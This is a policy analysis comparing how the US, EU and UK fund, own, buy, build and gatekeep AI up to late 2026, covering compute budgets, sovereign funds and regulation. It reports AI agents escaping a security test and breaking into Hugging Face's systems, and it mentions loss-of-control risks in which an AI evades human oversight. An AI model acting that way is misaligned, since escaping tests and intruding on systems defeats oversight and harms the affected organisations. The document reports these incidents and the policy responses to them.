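- The government will consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. These include loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight.
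- It will look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
- The NCSC and the institute will work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
- Officials will use frontier models to search for flaws in government systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000.

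Only the last two commit the government to action, and neither binds developers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Polo also points out that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital, and not to the company whose model caused it. A hospital may never learn that an AI agent was responsible. The developer has the model's logs and is usually much better placed to find out.

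The Budget of 28 October gave the institute an additional £120 million, plus £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments*. The £120 million is nearly twice the institute's annual budget and, spread over three years, would raise its yearly funding by about 60%.

The cyber bill may go further than Narayan's announcement. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece, reports that the government proposed a new clause in mid-October giving itself broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passed such a clause, Britain would have a legal right of access for the first time. However, Burnham's description of the bill on 30 November covered essential services, data centres and IT providers, and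 did not mention AI developers.

### Does expertise have to come first?

The government's main argument is that a law achieves little if officials don't understand what they are regulating. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compares the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four people. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had little effect because the state could not enforce them.

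The comparison supports hiring experts but is a poor argument for delaying a law, because Parliament created the factory inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter mills. AISI has had three years to build expertise and already has more technical staff than the EU unit that enforces binding rules.

A better argument for voluntary testing is that companies may share more when they aren't compelled to. De Zoete attributes the institute's access to "trusted relationships" with developers. OpenAI let testers use models that did not refuse requests and read the reasoning of its safety monitor, and it might have shared less with an official who could fine it. A law could require access to a model, but requiring a company's engineers to be candid about its weaknesses would be harder.

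Byrne's committee wants to keep that cooperation by giving the powers to a separate regulator. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service that a company can't make safe, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide what level of risk is acceptable. This would only partly protect cooperation, because developers would know that anything they showed the institute could reach the regulator. But at present, companies set their own safety thresholds and judge whether their models meet them.

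A British law might not have secured the missing models in September. Anthropic could have followed the White House's request despite a British legal demand and kept Mythos 5.1 off the British market, where only approved organisations could have used it anyway. A law would have had more force for a widely sold model such as Claude Opus 5.5, because refusing access could have lost Anthropic its British customers. But enforcing the law that way would also have deprived British businesses of a model they wanted to use.

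## What AI capability is the UK government paying for?

Some of the American models that the AI Security Institute tests come from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The government at the time made no formal statement about the sale, and Parliament's official record for that year mentions DeepMind only once, according to Davies in *A Lost Decade?*.

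The sale of DeepMind has become the standard example of a successful British company sold to a foreign owner. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the government's AI taskforce, asked whether ministers should have blocked the sale and whether Britain should buy DeepMind back. But DeepMind gave access to compute as one of its reasons for selling. An independent DeepMind would still have needed that compute, and Britain had little to offer. Britain fell from third in the world for computing capacity in 2005 to tenth by 2023, with 1.4% of the total.

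### Public supercomputers

In 2023 the Conservative government promised to build an exascale computer (one that can perform at least 10^18 calculations a second) in Edinburgh. The new Labour government shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers for AI. It said the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project, with a budget of up to £750 million.

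By then the government had also adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written for it by the investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025. The plan's compute target was to expand the AIRR 20-fold by 2030. The government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 committed up to £2 billion to compute, including more than £1 billion for the AIRR and the £750 million for Edinburgh.

The AIRR's largest machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It cost the public £225 million, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. Twenty machines of that size would have about 109,000 chips and 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

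### The £1.1 billion hardware plan

On 8 June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced a package for British makers of AI chips. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) values the package at over £1.1 billion. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* gives the same figures for an "AI sovereignty plan", but the package deals almost entirely with hardware.

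| Item | Amount | Announced before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million | £100 million for chips, possibly all of it |
| Venture fund led by the American firm Playground Global | Up to £150 million | None |
| Developing and testing new chips | £120 million | None |
| Training engineers and chip designers | £80 million | £35 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million | None |

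It is unclear how much of this money is new, because the £750 million for the supercomputer may be part of an earlier commitment. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* presents it as new, but the supercomputer will join the AIRR in 2030, and the government had already promised over £1 billion to expand the AIRR by that year. If the £750 million comes out of that sum, about £330 million of the plan was new; otherwise, about £980 million was. Both figures include £150 million for the Playground fund, which the state-owned British Business Bank would invest rather than spend. In June, that investment still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations.

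The Edinburgh machine also has a budget of £750 million, but it is a separate project and not part of the £1.1 billion. It will mainly do high-precision modelling, for example of the climate. By June 2026, almost two years after shelving the original project, the government had not invited companies to bid for the new one.

The AI supercomputer's budget includes £400 million for specialised chips. The government will spend £150 million of this through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets an agreed specification. The chips must outperform the best existing ones at inference, which means running models rather than training them. A start-up with such a promise can show investors that it has a customer. British firms still have to compete for the money.

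### The Sovereign AI fund

The government also buys shares in start-ups through Sovereign AI, a venture fund that it launched in April 2026 with £500 million. James Wise, a partner at the investment firm Balderton, chairs it. The fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a young company, on market terms and alongside private investors. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists other kinds of help:

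- free use of public supercomputers, up to 1 million chip-hours per start-up;
- government contracts worth up to £100 million in total, under which companies keep their intellectual property;
- grants for datasets and automated laboratories;
- repayment of visa costs for researchers and engineers from abroad.

The free computing time can come with a condition. Five of the first six start-ups that received compute but no investment gave the fund a right of first refusal, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups*. This gives the fund the first option to invest when the start-up next raises money, so the public may eventually get a return on the compute.

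By the end of November 2026, the fund had invested in at least eight companies. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* names the first three, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) counts the chip designer OLIX as the fifth. Three more followed in November.

| Company | What it develops | What is known of its valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Systems that run AI models across different types of chip | Not announced with the investment |
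| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | Not announced with the investment |
| Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing drugs | Not announced with the investment |
| OLIX | Inference chips | Over $1 billion |
| Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry, based on the laws of physics | Not announced with the investment |
| Fractile | Inference chips | Over £5 billion |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing military AI | $450 million |

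The fund treats the size of each investment as commercially sensitive, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026), but its usual limits give some idea. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports a valuation of over £5 billion for Fractile, so £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of the company.

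A shareholder of that size can't stop a foreign takeover, and a fund that invests on market terms may not want to. If Sovereign AI had existed in 2014 and owned part of DeepMind, Google's offer would have been a success for the fund. Ministers have a stronger tool in the National Security and Investment Act, which since January 2022 has let them block takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI, even when the government owns no shares. The fund can make a sale less necessary by helping a company find money and compute in the UK.

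It has no rule against companies with foreign owners, though. One of its first three investments was in Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent, Alphabet, created out of DeepMind.

### The October Budget

Four days before the Budget of 28 October, the Treasury announced another AI package. The items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to about £620 million. Two-thirds of this is for security, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for defences against cyberattacks. British AI companies and chip design get £138 million: £60 million for the Sovereign AI fund, £60 million for its contracts with start-ups and £18 million for a chip-design academy.

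These sums don't seem to repeat anything in the June plan, although both packages pay to train chip designers. The £18 million for the academy is separate from the £18 million for hardware security. The amount the fund now has for buying shares is less clear. Sovereign AI's website gives its size as more than £600 million, which fits if the original £500 million included the first £100 million for contracts and the Budget added both sums of £60 million. If so, at most £460 million is left for shares and the fund's other programmes.

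The largest project is an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models. The credits are worth less than cash because the lab can spend them only with those two companies. They may also cost the companies far less than £200 million, since the companies set their own prices. If the US government restricted foreign access to a model again, as it did with Fable 5, the lab could lose access to that model. When the lab was announced, Eastern Eye noted that its remit and operations were still unclear.

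### American data centres in Britain

Private companies are paying for most of the new compute in Britain, and many of the largest promises have come from American companies. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the UK and US governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. At the same time, American technology companies promised to invest about £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which was to start with up to 8,000 chips.

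These promises were easy to suspend. The US government paused work on the agreement in December 2025 over other trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax. In April 2026 OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold, citing the cost of energy and regulation.

The government's main contribution is to designate "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get help with planning and grid connections. It had announced four by late 2025 but was still seeking an investor for the South Wales site, according to the government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. At the time, ministers claimed more than £78 billion of investment in British AI since Labour took office. In June 2026 the hardware plan put confirmed private investment in the zones at £28 billion, though neither figure measures how many chips are running.

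A data centre in Britain brings jobs and faster connections, but it wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running for British users in June 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) recommends that Britain ask foreign partners for joint development and knowledge transfer. British engineers would keep that knowledge even if the foreign company left.

### A British frontier model?

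The government is focusing on selected parts of the AI industry rather than trying to reproduce everything that American companies do. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) favours a "sovereign edge" in areas where Britain is already strong over a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. Under the hardware plan, the government similarly seeks "strategic leverage" in parts of the supply chain.

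Yet the fund has also given computing time to Cosine, a London company that is developing what it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model, Lumen Sovereign. Cosine is training it from scratch on Isambard-AI. Customers will be able to run it on their own machines, without an internet connection if necessary. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among the companies that have agreed to help design it, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026), though they signed memoranda of understanding rather than orders. Cosine wants the model ready by the end of 2026, and it was still in development in late October.

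Britain's public compute is far too small to train a model that could compete with the leading American models. The table assumes, as for the European laboratory launched in Paris, that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training.

| Compute | Training operations |
|---|---|
| One start-up's maximum award, 1 million chip-hours | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 7 × 10^25 |
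| xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 |
| The whole AIRR for a year, at its 2030 target | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| One of the largest current training runs (estimate) | More than 3 × 10^27 |

The maximum award is about a seventh of the EU's compute threshold for classifying a model as having systemic risk. Even with no other users, Isambard-AI would need more than 40 years to complete one of the largest current training runs. The expanded AIRR would need more than two years for the same run, and the largest runs will probably be much bigger by 2030.

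A bank or ministry could still use Lumen Sovereign to review legal documents or check suspicious payments, and no foreign government could withdraw it. Many such tasks don't need the best model. Lumen Sovereign's usefulness for cyber defence, another of Cosine's priorities, is more doubtful, because attackers may be using much stronger models.

Organisations can get similar control from an open-weight model, which they download and run themselves. They would depend on foreign developers for the next version, but nobody could switch off the one they had. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* argues that Britain should set up a national open-source AI lab instead of trying to copy the American companies. This would cost much less than frontier training, though the defence ministry might hesitate to rely on a model whose training it could not inspect.

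Ineffable Intelligence is a different kind of bet. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. He wants to build AI that discovers new knowledge from its own experience, without depending on human data. If this works, Britain could have a frontier developer without first catching up with OpenAI's methods. But Ineffable would probably need far more compute than the state can offer, so it would face the same pressure that led DeepMind to sell.

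### Or leverage over those who build them?

Leverage would mean that Britain still uses foreign models, but the companies that make them need something from Britain. AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued for this when the fund invested in OLIX: "Countries that build chips will build leverage." The Netherlands has such leverage through ASML's machines. Chip companies can also earn money and create jobs, even if the government never uses them to bargain. Ministers often say that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring in $50 billion, but they have not shown why Britain should expect to win that share.

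British chip designers are a long way from ASML's position. OLIX and Fractile compete with each other as well as with Nvidia, and OLIX was founded only in 2024. Both rely on factories abroad because Britain has no plant that can make the most advanced chips. Fractile's investors include Alphabet's CapitalG. Even Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs appear in many leading AI chips, mostly belongs to SoftBank of Japan. Ministers could restrict exports of British technology whoever owned the company, but doing so would damage the firms they had paid to build up. Any leverage is likely to take years to develop, whereas the White House was already limiting British access to new models in September 2026.

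Leverage is still the more realistic aim at this level of spending. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that technology executives asked the government in September for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. Even that is less than three times what Anthropic spent in 2025. By contrast, the chip programme can make a difference with £150 million, because an early order of that size matters a great deal to a start-up.

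The government's science advisers don't think it has properly made this choice. In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology privately urged ministers to draw up an AI sovereignty plan, with clear responsibility for deciding where Britain needs control and where trusted access to foreign models is enough. The government published the advice on 19 October. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports the council's warning that Britain could end up as merely a high-value customer for AI. A week before the Budget, which gave more money to the existing schemes, the trade body UKAI complained that the fund, the hardware plan and the Action Plan still didn't form a single strategy, according to ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*.

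## Are the three moving in the same direction?

By December 2026 the American, European and British governments were all spending on AI infrastructure and justifying it on grounds of sovereignty or national advantage. This makes them look more alike than in 2023, but the resemblance is much closer in some roles than in others.

The table rates each government from 0 to 3. For the first four roles, 0 means nothing of note, 1 something small or indirect, 2 something substantial that leading developers could still do without, and 3 something a leading developer depends on. For gatekeeping, 1 means officials can test models if developers agree, 2 that they can demand information, and 3 that they can stop a model. The ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be meaningless.

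| Role | Late 2023 | Spring 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder: US | 2: chip-factory subsidies (law, money committed) | 2: the same (law, money committed) | 2: the same with a larger tax credit (law, money committed); Genesis Mission (mostly money announced) |
| Funder: EU | 1: research grants (money committed) | 1: research grants (money committed); InvestAI (money announced) | 1: research grants (money committed); gigafactories (money announced) |
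| Funder: UK | 1: research grants (money committed) | 1: research grants (money committed) | 1: research grants (money committed); chip development (money announced) |
| Owner: US | 0 | 0 | 1: Intel and other companies (money committed) |
| Owner: EU | 1: French stake in Mistral (money committed) | 1: the same (money committed) | 1: the same, with new investment (money committed); €50 billion fund (money announced) |
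| Owner: UK | 0 | 0 | 1: small stakes in start-ups (money committed) |
| Customer: US | 0 | 1: Claude in military use (money committed) | 2: several developers' models across the Pentagon (money committed, up to a ceiling) |
| Customer: EU | 0 | 0 | 1: French forces' agreement with Mistral (voluntary) |
| Customer: UK | 0 | 0 | 1: advance order for chips (money announced) |
| Builder: US | 1: national laboratories' supercomputers (money committed) | 1: the same (money committed) | 2: larger AI machines with company partners (part committed, part announced) |
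| Builder: EU | 1: public supercomputers (money committed) | 1: first AI factories (money committed) | 2: 19 AI factories (money committed); joint laboratory (money announced) |
| Builder: UK | 1: Isambard-AI (money committed); Edinburgh machine (money announced) | 1: Isambard-AI (money committed); 20-fold expansion (money announced) | 1: Isambard-AI (money committed); two larger machines (money announced) |
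| Gatekeeper: US | 2: duty to report safety tests (law) | 1: testing (voluntary) | 3: export licences (law, disputed); review before release (voluntary) |
| Gatekeeper: EU | 0: AI Act still under negotiation | 0: AI Act in force, but not yet its duties on models (law) | 3: duties, fines and recalls (law) |
| Gatekeeper: UK | 1: testing (voluntary) | 1: testing (voluntary) | 1: testing (voluntary) |

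No rating was lower in December 2026 than in late 2023. The only drop in between came when President Trump revoked the US reporting requirement, and US involvement has since risen well above its earlier level. The table has no 3s outside gatekeeping, because no leading developer depends on any of these governments for money, chips or sales.

### Ratings open to dispute

The United States is currently rated 3 for gatekeeping because Anthropic complied with the Fable 5 letter. No court has settled whether the letter is legal. If a court ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, the rating would fall back towards 1.

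The table also leaves out American controls on chip exports because they apply to hardware. But these controls limit what Chinese developers can train, and a reader who counts that as gatekeeping would give the US a 3 at all three dates. On that view, Washington never withdrew, and in 2026 it subjected American companies to a kind of control it already used against foreign ones.

The US gets a 2 as a funder, although its subsidies go to chipmakers and it has refused to underwrite AI developers. After OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of federal support in late 2025, David Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (WTOP News, *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects*, 2025).

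The EU's ratings as owner and customer depend on whether national governments count as part of the EU. The French state holds the stake in Mistral and is the party to the military agreement, so the EU would score 0 in both roles if national governments were excluded. The gigafactories could also go in another row, since the public money will buy computing time. They appear under funding because those purchases are mainly meant to help companies finance the sites.

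Britain's score of 1 for gatekeeping is generous, because AISI cannot delay anything. Its score of 1 as a customer seems reasonable, even though UKTN's opinion piece *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) cites £8 billion of government contracts with large American technology companies. That estimate covers far more than AI models, and it is better evidence of Britain's dependence on these suppliers than of its influence over them.

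### Compute and money

The second table puts the three on a common scale. The amounts per head are based on populations of 340 million, 450 million and 69 million, and exchange rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.35 to the pound.

| Measure | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI supercomputing power, 2025 | About 75% | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2024 | $471 billion | About $50 billion | $28 billion |
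| The same, per head | $1,400 | $110 | $410 |
| A leading public programme | Genesis Mission, over $5 billion | Gigafactories, up to €10 billion | Compute Roadmap, up to £2 billion |
| The same, per head | $15 | $26 | $39 |

The compute shares come from a dataset that Epoch AI maintains. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built it from public records for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In March 2025, the US machines in the dataset had 17 times the total computing power of the EU machines. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so a single new machine can noticeably change a small country's share.

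*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, uses the same data up to July 2025 and puts the EU's share at 4.8% and the US share at 74%. However, the monthly series in the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025) implies a US share of only 64%. Britain's share is about 0.5% whichever total is used. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) puts it at 3%, but that figure covers data centres of every kind, many of them unsuited to AI.

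In the same series, public computers appear to account for most of the known capacity in Britain and Germany. The British total tripled in June 2025, and the increase matches the size of Isambard-AI, which would make that computer about two-thirds of Britain's known capacity. Germany's total rose tenfold in the same month, by about the size of JUPITER. The dataset probably exaggerates the public share, because governments publicise their computers and companies often don't.

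More recent estimates suggest that the American lead is growing. European governments are building more compute than before, but so far American companies are building it faster. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the US. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, breaks Epoch AI's figures down by year and puts the American share at 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario by a group of AI experts, assumes that Europe has about 5% now and projects a rise to 8% in 2028, then a fall to slightly above 5% in 2031.

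A chip's location also doesn't determine who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is in Europe.

Private investment is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, equal to about 60% of the total for the previous twelve years. Per person, Britain attracted almost four times as much as the EU between 2013 and 2024, but less than a third as much as the US.

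The three rank differently on public money per head, with the British programme in the table the largest and the American one the smallest. However, the programmes run over different periods, and most of the EU's money is not yet available. Including the CHIPS Act would reverse the order, because its $52 billion comes to about $150 per American, though most of that pays for factories that make chips of all kinds.

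Stanford HAI also found that the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or $60 per head. The British government awarded $1.6 billion, or $23 per head, compared with about $6 in Germany and $5 in France. The European figures, including Britain's, leave out grants, so they overstate the US lead. The gap between Britain and its neighbours could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest, depending on which governments gave more in grants.

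All these sums are small compared with what companies spend. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, which is roughly 2% of US GDP, or nearly $2,000 per American.

### What one developer has promised to spend

Anthropic's updated share prospectus of November 2026 lists $895.4 billion in spending commitments running until 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, has estimated that sovereignty in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe almost $600 billion over a decade. Anthropic's commitments are about 50% larger than that estimate, though they cover a longer period.

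Anthropic may not spend everything it has committed, because it can cancel some of its agreements. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier version of the prospectus, in which the commitments totalled $518 billion. About 80% of that sum was either impossible to cancel or owed whether or not Anthropic used the computers. But the company could end most of its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

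The yearly cost is easier to compare with a public budget. Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that rate:

- the UK's £2 billion for compute would last ten days;
- the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission would last less than three weeks;
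- the full €10 billion of public money for gigafactories would last about six weeks.

A government that funded a frontier developer alone would bear costs and risks that a private developer can share. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, so its customers pay for much of what it does. Taxpayers would have to cover all the costs of a state laboratory without customers. Anthropic also shares its risks. For one equipment purchase, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are lending the money, and the chip designer Broadcom has agreed to cover up to about $43 billion of possible losses. The government would also have to compete for scarce chips with companies that have already reserved supplies for years ahead.

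The cost of work at the frontier also grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). They conclude that small and middle powers can realistically control how they run models and handle data, but cannot train new models at the leaders' pace.

This doesn't rule out every public developer. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, which a large European country could afford if it gave AI a priority similar to defence. A government could also settle for a model some way behind the best. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Such a model would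 be good enough for many public services, but the government would have to pay for a new one every year or so to avoid falling further behind.

### How far they have converged

The case for convergence is strongest on infrastructure. All three governments now hold shares in technology companies, run larger public computers and help companies build data centres, while leaving most of the financing to private investors. But many other governments are doing the same. GZERO Media cites an estimate that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the US and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, including projects in India, Japan and Singapore. Spending on domestic infrastructure is therefore weak evidence that these three in particular are converging.

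US aims also conflict with those of the EU and Britain, despite the shared language. The US wants other countries to run on American chips and models, and has a programme to sell them. The EU and Britain want to be able to manage if the US cuts off their access, which becomes harder the more the American policy succeeds. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states", in practice the US and China, and "dependent states". By that division, the EU and Britain have much more in common with each other than either has with the US.

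The three divide differently on gatekeeping. The US and the EU can now both force a model off their markets, while the UK still relies on consent. The EU's power comes from a law on AI, whereas the US's comes from export and procurement laws written for other purposes.

The AI Act also covers British firms that sell in the EU. Any ambitious firm will want to do so, as Alexandru Voica of the British AI developer Synthesia points out in Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. This narrows the difference for companies but gives British ministers no power to stop a model.

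The biggest difference is whether the leading developers are domestic. The US government has jurisdiction over the headquarters, staff and model weights of nearly all of them. The EU has such jurisdiction only over Mistral and a few smaller companies. It can keep an American model off the European market and fine the developer, but it can't easily stop the developer from training the next one in the United States. DeepMind's laboratory is in Britain, but its parent company is American.

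### Does the US now intervene most directly?

The US government may intervene the most of the three, but US laws are not quite the lightest. Although Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers, California has. Britain has no such law, either national or local.

The second half has more support. Of the three governments, only the US is known to have taken a frontier model off the market. It also got OpenAI to restrict a release, ordered its own agencies to stop using a developer's products and kept new models from an allied government's testers. The EU has so far sent requests for information. If directness means changing what a particular developer does with a particular model, the US is clearly the most direct.

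Several facts count against that reading:

- The American interventions were narrow and some were brief. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, and officials left comparable models alone.
- Most releases in the US still need nobody's approval, whereas the EU's duties apply to every developer of a sufficiently large model from the start of training.
- In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon acted partly as a dissatisfied customer.
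- Interventions like the Fable 5 letter make headlines, but a developer that adds a safeguard to satisfy the AI Office may never mention it. The EU's influence is probably larger than the public record suggests.

The US has intervened more forcefully than the EU, but less broadly. Developers can read the AI Act and plan for it, but they could not have planned for the Commerce Department's letter. When the US government acted against Fable 5, users everywhere lost the model, including those in Paris and London, whereas Americans could keep using a model if the European Commission recalled it from the European market.

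## What explains the direction each has taken?

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States repealed its main safety rule for developers and then began stopping individual models. The EU passed a binding law and started planning large data centres, while the UK expanded its testing without legislating. These changes have six common explanations, which dates and comparisons can help to test.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
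|---|---|
| New capabilities and incidents | Governments act soon after a model or an accident reveals a new danger |
| Rivalry with China | Governments act when China catches up, and go easy on their own developers |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Governments that rely on others spend on their own chips and models, especially after a threat to supply |
| Cost of frontier development | Governments support what they can afford and leave the largest models to companies |
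| Lobbying and party politics | Policy changes with the people in power and follows what companies ask for |
| Public opinion | Policy changes after opinion does, and places with similar opinions adopt similar policies |

More than one can be right, because whatever made a government act may have little to do with its choice of instrument.

### The American turn of spring 2026

The best evidence that new capabilities explain the US shift is its timing. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by the end of the month the White House was opposing wider access to it. On 5 May the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's plans.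 Trump signed the order on pre-release review eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

The government's dealings with Anthropic that spring also suggest that capabilities mattered, because officials wanted the company's Mythos model even while the administration was trying to punish the company. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column by a journalist engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes some officials phasing out Anthropic's products because of the Pentagon dispute while others tried to give more agencies access to Mythos. The NSA was already using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software.

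Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, adds two causes: other countries had begun to write AI rules, and David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Neither fits the dates as well. The EU's duties on frontier models had applied since August 2025 with no visible effect on Washington. Sacks still had enough influence in May to stop the first signing with a phone call, yet twelve days later Trump signed a version with a shorter review period.

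Party politics explains the earlier change in US policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, although AI models had not become safer. But a change of government can't explain the return to pre-release review in June 2026, because the president and the party in power were the same as a year before.

### Agents that escaped from tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded by calling for safety testing and disclosure of such incidents to be mandatory, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported similar cases at the end of the month, and Representative Lori Trahan said that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". FedScoop's *Public interest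 coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* also describes a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would require developers to build "kill switches" to shut down their models quickly.

CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that in September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after noticing what the agents were doing. Hawley held a hearing on 30 September and suggested that the rule for developers should be "if you break it, you pay for it". The law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without proof that it was at fault. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm would apply it when AI agents injure or kill people or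 damage critical infrastructure.

By early December none of this had become federal law. Agencies finished the government's review framework on 1 August, a deadline that Trump had set seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it wasn't a response to the escapes either. But the escapes overshadowed the White House meeting about the framework three days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

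The incidents had a clearer effect on the White House Accord of 29 September, in which companies promised to make sure their models don't break into other systems. But the companies were already taking some of these steps or had committed to them before, as the Associated Press notes in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The incidents gave supporters of binding rules a better argument and some Republican allies, but the government has so far responded with a voluntary agreement.

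### China as an argument for opposite policies

Rivalry with China can't explain on its own why US policy changed, because it was present throughout. The United States began restricting chip exports to China in 2022, before Biden created the reporting duty, and continued to restrict them while Trump abolished that duty and introduced a voluntary review.

The timing of China's best-known advances weakens this explanation, because they did not come in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and American policy then became looser. The model that worried officials in Washington in April 2026 was American, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only in July, after Trump had signed the order.

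Rivalry with China helps explain why the review is short and voluntary. According to the R Street Institute, industry leaders argued that a 90-day review would slow American developers relative to China. Trump cut it to 30 days. Senators made the same argument at Hawley's hearing. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned that assumption, arguing that China's government tightly restricts the internet and social media and so seems unlikely to let AI agents operate freely in its economy.

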